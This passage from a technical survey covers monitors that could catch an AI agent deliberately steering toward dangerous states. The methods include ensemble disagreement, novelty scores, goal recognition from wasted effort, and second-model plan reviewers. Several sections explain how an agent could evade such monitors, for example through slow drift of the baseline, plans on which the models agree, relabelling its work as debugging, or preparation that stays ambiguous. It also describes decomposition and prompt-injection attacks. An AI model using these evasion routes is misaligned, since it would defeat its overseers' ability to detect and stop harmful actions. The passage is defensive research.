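| Wipe the live disk | (1.0, 4.0) | (0.2, 4.9) | (0.6, 5.4) | 1.46 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor allows the first action and holds the second. The distance of 1.46 is between models 1 and 3, √(0.4² + 1.4²). The wipe would actually leave no copies, which none of the models predicted. Their average prediction is 0.6 copies, which might well count as close to the usual one copy under a distance score. But most of the 1.46 comes from disk space, so a builder who cares about the records should give the number of copies more weight.

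Disagreement fails when all the models are wrong in the same way. Every wipe in the firm's history was of a retired disk, so all three models could easily have learned that wipes are harmless and forecast (1.0, 4.0) for the live disk too. The disagreement would then be zero. If the input left out the disk's name, as the status page does, this failure would be certain, because the models would receive identical inputs for both wipes. Models that share their training data and architecture are likely to share some errors. An agent that knows about the monitor could also look for plans on which the models agree, so shared errors would be more common among the plans it proposes than among plans in general.

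Ordinary randomness can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose each model k forecasts an average μₖ and a variance σₖ² for tomorrow's number of waiting jobs. The total uncertainty then has two parts:

total variance = average of the σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

The σₖ² describe how much the number varies from night to night, and the spread of the μₖ shows how much the models disagree. If the models forecast averages of 39, 40 and 41 jobs, each with a standard deviation of 15, the average σₖ² is 225 and the variance of the μₖ is less than 1. This situation is familiar but noisy, and a monitor that scores the total variance, or that compares one random forecast from each model, would treat it as novel. Scoring only the variance of the μₖ avoids this in principle, but it relies on the models estimating the noise correctly, which is harder in unfamiliar states.

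Liu, Dass and colleagues report a related mistake in two earlier robot monitors that compare several copies of the policy. The copies disagreed at moments such as grasping and releasing, where the demonstrations vary, so the monitors gave many false positives.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) apply the idea to robot safety filters, programs that override a robot's action when it would lead to a failure. A filter that relies on a single world model can classify a dangerous state as safe because the model's training data contained nothing like it. Their filter also treats states where the world model is highly uncertain as hazards, and overrides actions that would lead to them or to known failures. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm.

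### Choosing the reference distribution

A state can be unusual compared with the agent's training data, with its past deployment, or with what would have happened without the agent. The same state can be unusual by one of these comparisons and ordinary by another.

Comparing predicted states with the agent's training data can show where the agent may no longer be competent. This is sensible for a robot that learned one task from a few hundred demonstrations, but much less useful for an agent built on a large language model, whose training text describes nearly everything, including deleted databases.

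Past deployment, such as the 10,000 status pages in the maintenance example, is a narrower reference and usually closer to what an operator means by "unusual". But if the firm moves to a new hosting company, every state becomes novel even though the agent has done nothing odd. The operator then has to update the reference. Regular updates could let an agent steer slowly without being noticed, because if it moves a little further each week, its earlier steps become part of the record of normal behaviour.

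The third reference is a second forecast in which the agent has no influence. The hosting company's move happens in both forecasts, so it cancels out when they are compared. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) works out this comparison in detail for recommenders that may change their users' tastes.

The method begins with a user model, which estimates a person's current preferences from the record of what a recommender showed them and what they clicked on. A fixed rule, supplied by the designer, converts those preferences and a new list of items into the probability of a click on each item. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded clicks. To test a new recommender before deployment, the program lets it choose a list, samples a click from the user model and adds both to the history.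 Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how the recommender would change people's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the way preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations. They measure the distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift as

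D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The product xₜ · uₜ is how much the user values the item. D is therefore large when users like the items they pick only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's tastes were a point on a circle. All users started near 130°, but their clicks became more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender had a reason to push them there. The user model learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users strongly away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. One trained only for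 immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

Engagement over a run was 7.49 for the long-term recommender and 5.71 for the short-term one. Valued by natural preferences, the same items scored −1.09 and 2.01, so D, the difference, was about 8.6 and 3.7. The researchers then trained a long-term recommender to do well by its users' current, initial and natural preferences together. Its D was about 0.7. Its engagement was 5.28, a reduction they call slight, though it is about 30% below the unrestrained version's.

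Those distances use the true rules of the simulation, which a real operator would not have. With the learned user model, the estimate of D for the unrestrained long-term recommender was about 3.5, less than half the true value. For the restrained one it was about 1.5, roughly double the true value. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the learned model still ranked the recommenders sensibly, but an alarm also needs a threshold. A threshold of 5 would have caught the manipulative recommender on the true distances but missed it on the estimated ones. The estimates were probably off because of the difficulty described above, that a recommender that pushes users into a narrow range of states produces histories unlike those the model learned from.

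The experiment also favours the method in other ways. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not every real setting is like this. Real users change their minds for many more reasons than simulated users do. Random recommendations are also an imperfect stand-in for no influence, because they caused some drift themselves in the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues reran.

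For a software agent, the baseline is harder to choose. Random commands on a live server would be dangerous, so a random agent can't be the safe reference. Doing nothing is easy to forecast, but operators deploy agents to change things, so every useful action would count as a departure. The best baseline for the maintenance agent is probably the behavior of the script or person that did the job before.

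### What robot monitors have achieved

Most measurements of early warning come from studies of robots that fail by accident, for example because an object is an unfamiliar size or small errors in movement build up. These studies show how well forecasts and novelty scores work in general, but not how well they detect deliberate steering.

Liu, Dass and colleagues combined their distance score with a classifier that estimates whether a predicted state leads to failure, which they trained on moments just before a human had stepped in. They evaluated the robot, monitor and human as a team on four assembly and packing tasks. In the third round of deployment, the team succeeded in 82.9% to 100% of runs. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier system that doesn't simulate the future, succeeded in 57.5% to 88.1% with a similar number of interventions. In the two simulated tasks, the monitor's two parts worked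 better together than either did alone.

In a separate test, a person watched every run and intervened when necessary. The monitor's alarms matched the person's judgement better than the alarms of three other systems did. Of the time steps that either the monitor or the person marked as risky, however, both marked only 21% to 32%. The study gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, and its timing measure treats early and late alarms alike. Each task had only one human operator.

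FIPER raises an alarm only if a robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also uncertain, meaning that the policy generates widely scattered actions when sampled repeatedly. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope, and caused failures by changing the size, shape or starting position of objects. They set the alarm thresholds using 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real one. With the preferred thresholds, FIPER flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. On failed runs, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length. Stricter thresholds reduced false alarms to 16%, but they also reduced the share of failures caught to 72% and delayed the average alarm to 47% of the maximum run length.

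ReAP has a detector that scores the current camera image for signs of failure, and a predictor that forecasts the latent state after the next few proposed actions and scores it in the same way. Either can raise the alarm. Both learn from labelled failures, so ReAP's score measures risk rather than novelty. ReAP's evaluation compares alarms with an estimate of when each failure began. This is more informative than reporting how far through a run the alarm came, because an alarm 30% of the way through may come after the robot has already dropped a block.

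The table compares ReAP with FIPER and with random network distillation alone, on runs of two robot policies, OpenVLA and π₀, in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-10. The false-positive rates are calculated from the detection rates and balanced accuracies that Liu, Qing and colleagues report. Lead is the average time from the alarm to the start of the failure, as a share of the run. It is negative if the alarm came after the failure started, on average.

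| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | False-positive rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Random network distillation | 67% | 24% | −13.8% |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | −48.7% |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8.1% |
| π₀ | Random network distillation | 84% | 9% | −4.4% |
| π₀ | FIPER | 85% | 12% | −17.7% |
| π₀ | ReAP | 78% | 5% | +4.5% |

Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps with OpenVLA and 24 with π₀. Both monitors that score the novelty of current observations were late on average. Some other monitors warned earlier than ReAP but were useless in practice. One caught nearly every π₀ failure with a lead of 12%, but it also flagged about 93% of the successful runs.

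There are several reasons to read these leads cautiously. A language model that can process images estimated when each failure began, and the averages leave out failures that the monitor missed. ReAP's own developers made the comparison. FIPER may also have been at a disadvantage with OpenVLA, which normally gives only one action for each observation, so the developers had to generate the scattered actions artificially.

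It is also unclear how much of ReAP's lead comes from looking ahead. In one run of the OpenVLA test, the predictor alone caught 58 of 75 failures with 13 false alarms, and the detector alone caught 45 with 14. But the predictor predicted only one step ahead in that test, so its advantage probably came from having the proposed action as input. When the developers gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) fell from 0.76 to 0.67. With π₀, the detector did better. It caught 47 of 60 failures and the predictor caught 42, with two false alarms each. Extending the forecast from one step to 30 didn't make alarms earlier.

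ReAP's performance on unfamiliar tasks is probably the most relevant result for detecting novel states. Liu, Qing and colleagues left three of the ten tasks out of training and used them only to set thresholds and to test. Labelled failures had helped a good deal on familiar tasks but helped hardly at all on these. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.66 for random network distillation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

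Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FARM*, found a similar drop with a different design. FARM trains a very small network to read signs of failure from the internal states of a ready-made robot world model, which it leaves unchanged. The study measures the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing gives 50%. FARM reached 83.7% on familiar tasks and 65.7% on three new ones. The results for Mahalanobis distance fell from 77.2% to 61.1%, and those for random network distillation from 66.8% to 58.0%, even though both methods also used examples of failures in this study. The study reports no alarm threshold and therefore no detection or false-positive rate.

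After a quarter of the run, the figure for familiar tasks was already 75.1%, compared with about 83.4% at the end. On a real Franka robot arm, FARM scored 51.6%, hardly better than guessing, but this rose to 75.8% after further training on labelled runs from that robot. Its figures for the other real robots are less relevant to early warning, because Pei and colleagues calculated them from the last moments of each recording.

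### Why novelty alone flags too much

Reinforcement-learning researchers originally devised random network distillation to reward programs for exploring. A high score has therefore been used as a sign of both useful curiosity and trouble, and an operator can't tell which it indicates from the score alone. A research agent doing its job will reach novel states when it runs an experiment nobody has tried before. A debugging agent may deliberately put a test system into a broken state to find out why it breaks, which is legitimate even though it meets the definition of deliberate steering used here.

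The problem can be large even without such agents. In FIPER's robot tests, a monitor that measured the distance from the current observation to clusters of known ones flagged 76% of the successful runs. Many robots can handle a block of a new size, but a distance score doesn't measure whether they can.

FIPER reduces false alarms by requiring both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions before raising an alarm. When either sign was enough, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both, at the same preferred thresholds, flagged 35%. This works because robots that fail by accident tend to be uncertain about what to do. An agent that is deliberately steering toward a state may be quite certain, in which case requiring uncertain actions would suppress the alarm. Methods that make novelty scores more precise for accidents could therefore make them worse at catching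 deliberate steering.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to restrict what the score measures. The operator of the maintenance agent might ignore new file names and error messages, and score only the number of copies of the records, the agent's access rights and its connections to outside systems. Debugging sessions could also have their own reference set, made from earlier debugging sessions. Both approaches depend on someone anticipating which changes matter. Separate reference sets also contain less data each. The operator should decide which set applies, because an agent that made this choice could avoid the alarm by describing its work as debugging.

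## Telling deliberate steering from a side effect

A monitor can't determine from novelty scores why an agent chose its actions. Computer scientists have defined intention precisely enough to calculate it, but the calculation requires information that a monitor doesn't have during a run. In practice, a monitor has to use goal recognition, a cruder method that infers an agent's goal from its actions so far.

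### What "intends" can mean for a machine

The definitions rest on a counterfactual. An agent intends an outcome if it would have lost its reason for acting had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its beliefs, which are probabilities over possible causal models of the world, and by a utility function, which gives a number to each way things could turn out. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of the action a that the agent chose. Let EU(a′ | O as under a) be the expected utility of a different action a′ if the outcomes in a set O took the values they would have had under a. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in O if

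EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ | O as under a), for some alternative a′

and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. In other words, once O is settled, the agent could do something else and be at least as well off.

The formula uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have more than one reason to act. In one example, Louis plants a bomb that kills two people, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If either victim were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Testing one death at a time would therefore find that he intended neither. Treating both deaths as certain whatever he does removes his reason to plant the bomb, so the formula counts both as intended. The condition about smaller sets excludes by-products he doesn't care about.

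The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. For example, a man takes a job that earns him $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. For a software agent, an operator would have to decide whether the alternative is doing nothing or doing what the previous script did.

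Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* so that it picks out particular outcomes. A surgical robot that operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery as good as operating.

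Their definition of intention deliberately excludes side effects that the agent foresaw. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so under this definition he doesn't intend to destroy it. Some legal definitions would count the destruction as indirectly intended because it was almost certain. An agent that foresees the loss of a firm's records and ignores it would also be judged not to intend the loss, so a finding that an agent didn't intend harm doesn't show that its actions are safe.

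### Two agents that empty the same database

Two invented agents at the firm from the maintenance example illustrate the test. The first loses one point for every failed customer look-up and one point for every step it takes. It expects six failures tonight, so doing nothing would score −6. Deleting all the records takes one step and prevents any further look-ups, so it would score −1. If the records were going to disappear anyway, doing nothing would score 0 and the agent would not delete them. It deletes the records only when that is needed to empty the database, so it intends the empty database.

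The second agent earns ten points for moving the records to a new host and loses one point per step. A quick method takes three steps and leaves the database empty for a moment, with the records held only in memory. A slower method takes five steps but copies the records first, so the database is never empty. The agent chooses the quick method because it scores 7 instead of 5. It would make the same choice if the slow method were also certain to empty the database for a moment, because the scores would not change, so it passes through the novel state without intending to.

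The verdict reverses if the new host accepts records only when the old database is already empty. The agent then has to empty the database as a separate step, which it could skip if the database were guaranteed to be empty. Ward and colleagues count such means as intended. In their example, a robot acquires beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off, all in order to fetch coffee. Counting means as intended seems right for a monitor, because an agent may pursue a dangerous state just as persistently when it is a means as when it is the goal.

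Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own causal model, its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Developers can check this condition on paper. If nothing the agent values depends on whether the database is empty, the agent can't intend to empty it. If such a causal path does exist, the intention is possible but not certain. The check also depends on how well the developer knows what the agent values, and that knowledge is usually poor for an agent built on a language model.

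### What the test needs and a monitor lacks

Both definitions use the agent's beliefs and utility function, which a monitor can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a tester fixes the outcome in question and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the original definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the tester changes, and switches policy only when it strictly gains.

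They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and kept moving to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end.

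The definition gave less clear results for the language model GPT-4. When instructed to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead, which fits the definition. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or it may have changed the weight GPT-4 gave to being harmless. Under either explanation, the tester changed more than whether the user already knew how to make the explosive.

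A live monitor observes each run only once, so it can't remove the records to check whether the agent still tries to delete them. An operator could do this in a sandbox by editing the copy so that the records are already gone, then restarting the agent from the same point. A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the operator would need many restarts with and without the edit, and would still face the problem from the explosives example. The test is therefore better suited to checking an agent before deployment, or investigating after an alarm, than to raising the alarm.

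### Scoring goals by wasted effort

Goal recognition avoids these difficulties by using only the observed actions and a model of the environment. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the reverse of planning, which looks for actions that achieve a given goal. A recogniser starts with some of the actions and a list of candidate goals, and has to find the true one.

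*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) introduced a method that keeps every goal for which some lowest-cost plan contains the observed actions. Let c(G) be the minimum cost of a plan for goal G, and c(G, O) the minimum cost of a plan for G that includes the observed actions O in the order they occurred. Ordinary planning software can calculate both. The method keeps G if c(G, O) = c(G). One wasted step is enough to eliminate the true goal, and a little wandering can eliminate every goal.

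Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this yes-or-no answer with probabilities. They assume that an agent follows cheaper plans more often, with a plan of cost c having a probability proportional to exp(−βc). The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The probability of seeing O from an agent with goal G is then a ratio of two sums:

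P(O | G) = [sum of exp(−βc) over plans for G that contain O] / [sum of exp(−βc) over all plans for G]

If the cheapest plan dominates each sum, this simplifies to

P(O | G) ≈ exp(−β[c(G, O) − c(G)])

The difference in square brackets is the excess cost, the effort the agent has wasted if G is its goal. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with P(G), the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the agent act:

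P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / [sum of the same product over all candidate goals]

Ramírez and Geffner's own formula compares c(G, O) with the lowest-cost plan that does not contain O, instead of the lowest-cost plan overall. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) proved that for an agent moving around a map the two differences are equal, except when every lowest-cost route contains the observed locations. The example below uses the excess-cost version, which is simpler to calculate.

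### From 1% to 97%

Suppose the operator considers two goals the maintenance agent might have. The ordinary goal is to finish the night's work with the records intact, and the steering goal is an empty database. Past experience suggests a prior of 1% for steering. Each step carries a penalty of 1, β is 1, and any other constant factors are the same for both goals. The agent must complete the first five steps under either goal.

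This run differs from the earlier one only at step 7, where the agent removes the live disk's write protection instead of checking the queue. The wipe can't run until that protection is removed. An agent with the ordinary goal would have to reverse steps 6 and 7. Cancelling the wipe takes three steps, and including the wasted step 6 makes the excess 4. Restoring the protection takes three more, and including the wasted step 7 raises the excess to 8.

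| Actions seen | Excess cost, ordinary goal | Excess cost, steering goal | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5, the usual routine | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Step 6, queues the wipe of the live disk | 4 | 0 | 36% |
| Step 7, removes the write protection | 8 | 0 | 97% |

The prior odds of steering are 1 to 99. An excess of 4 for the ordinary goal multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, giving odds of 55 to 99, or a probability of 36%. An excess of 8 multiplies them by e⁸, or about 2,981, giving odds of roughly 30 to 1, or 97%. With Ramírez and Geffner's original formula, the probability would be 22% to 36% for an excess of 4 and 94% to 97% for an excess of 8, depending on how much worse a steering agent's plan would be if it had to avoid the observed actions.

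A monitor that holds each proposed action before it runs can include that action in the calculation. With a threshold of 50%, this monitor would stop the agent just before step 7, which gives a lead time of four steps, compared with zero for the input detector.

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions. If β is 0.5, because the agent is less careful about cost, an excess of 8 counts only as much as 4 does in the table, and the probability after step 7 is 36%. If β stays at 1 but the prior is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 23%.

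The table also leaves out the possibility that the agent is mistaken. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent and the observer both know the initial state completely, but an agent that has confused two disk names is wrong about that state. It would queue the same wipe and remove the same protection while believing it was doing ordinary work. If the operator adds this explanation, also with a prior of 1%, the probability of steering can't rise above 50%, because the same actions support both explanations equally, but either explanation is reason enough to stop the wipe.

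### Tests of goal recognition

In their tests, Ramírez and Geffner gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. One set of problems had a hacker with 15 possible goals, such as stealing data from particular servers or vandalising them. With 10% of the actions, the true goal was always among the most likely, but on average 1.8 goals tied for first place. With 50%, the true goal was always the only one in first place. A task with 20 possible goals, in which the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, was harder, and an average of six goals tied when the recogniser saw 10% of the actions.

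These results are weaker evidence for early warning than they appear. The researchers sampled actions from throughout the hidden plan instead of taking them from its beginning, so a small sample could include actions from near the end. They also gave all candidate goals equal prior probabilities, although steering should be rare. In a separate illustration, an agent takes an indirect path across a grid to one of six destinations. At step 3, the recogniser favours three wrong destinations. After step 7, it favours two, one of which was not among those three. The true destination stands out only after step 11.

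A planner that guarantees an optimal plan took between 26 and 188 seconds on average on a hacker problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 4 to 6 seconds, but on the block task it never ranked the true word among the most likely after seeing a tenth of the actions.

Masters and Sardina found a way to do most of the calculation in advance. On a map, the length of the route travelled so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the recogniser compares goals. Only the start, the current location and the remaining distance to each goal affect the ranking. With the exponential likelihood used above, the route travelled doesn't change the probabilities either. An operator could therefore calculate beforehand where the steering goal becomes likely, and watch the agent closely only when it gets there. For a software agent, the "location" would have to include every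 relevant fact, such as which disk is in the queue.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) analyse the environment rather than a particular run. They assume that agents take optimal routes to their goals and that an observer sees every action. A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it begins an optimal route to each of at least two goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment is the length of its longest such sequence, which is the largest number of actions an agent can take without revealing its goal.

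The paper's example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. In the maintenance example it is 5, because both goals share the first five steps.

To calculate worst-case distinctiveness, Keren and colleagues have a planner find routes for two imaginary agents with different goals. The agents get a small bonus for every step they take together, which keeps them together for as long as possible but is too small to draw either off its optimal route. The number of steps before they separate is the value for that pair of goals, and the worst-case distinctiveness is the largest value over all pairs.

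During a shared stretch, the recogniser stays at the prior. If agents with either goal produce the same actions with the same probabilities, Bayes' rule returns the prior whatever actions the monitor records. Any rule that raises an alarm based on actions alone must also fire equally often for both kinds of agent, so if it catches 90% of the steering agents, it flags 90% of the ordinary ones. More data, a better planner or a more detailed record of the actions would not change this.

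The limit applies only if the probabilities are equal, and sharing a route doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an ordinary agent could do the first five steps in any of ten equally efficient orders, while the steering goal requires one particular order. Seeing that order should multiply the odds of steering by ten, raising its probability from 1% to about 9%. The excess-cost formula misses this because it uses only the most efficient plan for each goal and doesn't count how many plans are equally efficient. An operator with records of ordinary runs could recover this evidence by counting how often each order occurs.

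### Moving the point where routes part

If a shared stretch is too long, the designer of the environment may be able to shorten it by removing actions, as Keren and colleagues do. In the airport, a single barrier makes passengers for the two gates take different routes from the first step, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0. Keren and colleagues accept only changes that don't lengthen the shortest route to any goal. Among the changes that reduce worst-case distinctiveness the most, they choose the one that removes the fewest actions.

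Such changes are not always available. Keren and colleagues tested four kinds of planning problem with a time limit of 30 minutes each. Their better search method found an improvement in 47% of problems in one kind of grid and 21% in another, but in only 14% of delivery problems and 9% of block-stacking problems. When it found one, the hidden stretch became about 3.4 steps shorter on average, or one step shorter in block-stacking. In one grid problem, forbidding a single move shortened the hidden stretch from 4 steps to 0. Some failures may be due to the time limit, since between 5% and 37% of the searches didn't finish.

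Operators of software agents have more freedom, because they can accept some inconvenience. The firm could require the maintenance agent to name the disks it plans to wipe before it starts, and give it a password that works only on those disks. An agent that intends to wipe the live disk and takes the shortest route must then name that disk at the first step, so the hidden stretch falls from five steps to zero. Ordinary runs get one step longer, which Keren and colleagues would not have allowed but which is a minor inconvenience for the firm. The agent could instead name a retired disk and request a second password later. This would delay the evidence, but the request would be unusual, and the firm could have a person approve it.

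Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the measure to agents that don't take the optimal route, whether deliberately or through lack of skill. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) deals with actions with uncertain results.

### Clumsy agents, missing goals and concealment

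Real agents often plan badly. A language-model agent may repeat a command or read files it doesn't need. Waste that serves neither goal has little effect on the comparison, because it adds the same number of extra steps to both. Errors that happen to bring the agent closer to the steering goal are more serious. The exponential formula implies that an ordinary agent wastes at least 4 steps in this way with a probability of roughly 2%. If 10% of recorded ordinary runs do so, and every steering run does, the probability of steering after step 6 is 9%, rather than the 36% given by the formula. An operator should therefore replace the formula with measured frequencies wherever there are enough ordinary runs to count.

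A list of candidate goals can also omit the real one. Bayes' rule distributes all the probability among the listed goals, so one of them always appears likely. If the agent pursues a third goal, and its path wastes 8 steps as a route to either listed goal, the probability of steering remains at 1% and the monitor raises no alarm. A simple precaution is to raise a separate alarm when the path wastes many steps even for the best-fitting goal. The operator could also define the steering goal more broadly, as any state whose predicted novelty exceeds a threshold. But harmless novel states may be only a step or two away from ordinary work, and then nearly everything the agent does would lie on a short route to one of them.

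Some recent systems have a language model propose the candidates. In *AutoToM* (2025), the model suggests a small set of possible beliefs and goals, the system discards the unlikely ones, and the model then estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. Similarly, in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model generates hypotheses about an agent, lists the actions each would lead to, and updates their probabilities after each observed action. In the paper's test cases, an agent walks between rooms to choose a restaurant, which is far simpler than running a company's servers. A language model can probably list more goals than one engineer would, but it can still omit a goal that nobody has described.

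Even a complete list of actions may fit more than one explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that behaviour only partly determines what an agent's model of the world is, and studies the range of future actions that remain possible given that uncertainty. An agent could behave as expected under familiar conditions and still have beliefs that lead it to act unexpectedly under new ones.

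The most serious objection is that an agent may choose actions that reveal little about its goal. The original worst-case distinctiveness measure does not account for this, because it assumes that agents take the most efficient route, and an agent willing to waste steps may be able to stay ambiguous for longer. Landmarks, the actions that every agent with a given goal must eventually take, limit how long this ambiguity can last. If the steering goal has a landmark that never occurs in ordinary runs, a monitor that sees every action will have evidence of steering by the time the agent takes that action. If there is no such landmark, the agent may reach the novel state without the estimated probability of steering ever rising above the prior.

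Confirming the wipe of the live disk is a landmark of this kind if there is no other way to empty the database. Nobody can prevent the loss once the confirmation runs, so the guaranteed warning is useful only if the monitor holds the confirmation for review first.

### Goal recognition and language-model agents

The published error rates described above come from planning benchmarks and maps, where a program can calculate exactly how much effort each plan takes. A language-model agent working on a company's computers has no model of its environment that would allow this calculation, and it is unclear what counts as effort for the agent. It may have no tendency to finish a task in ten commands rather than thirty, in which case wasted effort would be weak evidence about its goal.

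*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses language models as recognisers that infer another agent's goal from an incomplete list of its actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines whether language-model agents pursue goals consistently, which every method in this section assumes. Measuring the error rate for catching steering in such agents would require a different test, in which some agents have a hidden goal and the recogniser sees only the beginning of each run.

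Language-model agents often write down their plans and reasoning, which is evidence that robots and game-playing programs don't offer. Two agents that take the same first five steps may have written quite different plans.

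## Having a second model review plans and actions

A plan reviewer is a second model that reads an agent's stated plan, reasoning or proposed actions and rates how suspicious they are. It doesn't need a list of candidate goals or an estimate of how much effort each plan takes, because a language model can judge a plan written in ordinary words. Current reviewers are good at noticing when an agent openly commits to something harmful, but much worse at noticing preparation in which each step looks innocent. Deliberate steering would probably begin with that kind of preparation.

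### Setting up a reviewer

The operator first decides what the reviewer reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this the reviewer's view. The narrowest view is the agent's latest message. At step 8 of the maintenance run, a reviewer with this view would see only an instruction to confirm a pending wipe, which looks ordinary. A reviewer that reads the whole history would also see the command from step 6, which named the live disk. In one intermediate design, a first call to the model picks out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and a second call scores those quotations without reading the rest.

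The operator also chooses when the reviewer runs. A reviewer that runs after each command can't report the wipe until it has started. In the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues use, the agent usually announces an action before issuing the command, so a reviewer that reads the announcement can still stop the action.

Frequently reviewing a long history takes a lot of compute. In a run of 30 messages of 200 tokens each, a reviewer reads 6,000 tokens if it reads each message once, but 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 93,000 tokens if it rereads the whole history at every message. The larger total grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

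A reviewer that rereads the history may still give ten steps a mild suspicion score each and never raise an alarm. Keeping a running tally of the scores carries that suspicion forward. The tally has to subtract the score that an ordinary step receives, or every long run will eventually raise an alarm. Pramod and colleagues cite work in which tracking the build-up of suspicion was enough to catch an agent that spread a hidden task over many changes, while a longer history alone was not.

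Finally, the reviewer needs a question to answer and a scale. Most of the reviewers in this benchmark gave a score from 1 to 10 after two or three sentences of reasoning, and the researchers averaged five scores to reduce random variation. *OwlSight* (2026) describes a single shared monitor that accepts plain-language descriptions of its targets. An operator worried about steering could ask such a monitor whether a plan leads to a state that has not occurred before, and whether the task requires that state. In the benchmarks below, reviewers judge harm or malice instead, so their error rates apply only indirectly to these questions.

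Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help the reviewer separate harmful runs from harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with and without it. With Gemma 4 as the reviewer, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and slightly improved the separation. With Qwen3.6, it used 38 to 113 times as many and made the separation slightly worse.

### Judging what the agent does or what it is told

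Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare reviewers that judge the agent's actions with reviewers that judge the content of the conversation. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, and they tested 17 configurations on it. None of the agents has a hidden aim of its own. The harmful aim always comes from a user or a tool, and the agent either goes along with it or refuses.

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that look harmless separately. The benchmark has 582 such runs, 583 harmless runs for comparison, and 582 longer versions of the harmful runs with unrelated requests mixed in. In a prompt injection attack, a tool result such as an email contains a planted instruction that the agent may follow as if it came from the user. The benchmark has 1,881 runs in which the agent follows the instruction and 947 in which it ignores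 it. The remaining 1,644 transcripts are copies of harmful runs that end in a refusal.

The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the reviewer. In this table, AUC (also used for FARM above) is the chance that a harmful run scores higher than a harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing. "Caught" is the share of harmful runs flagged when the reviewer may flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

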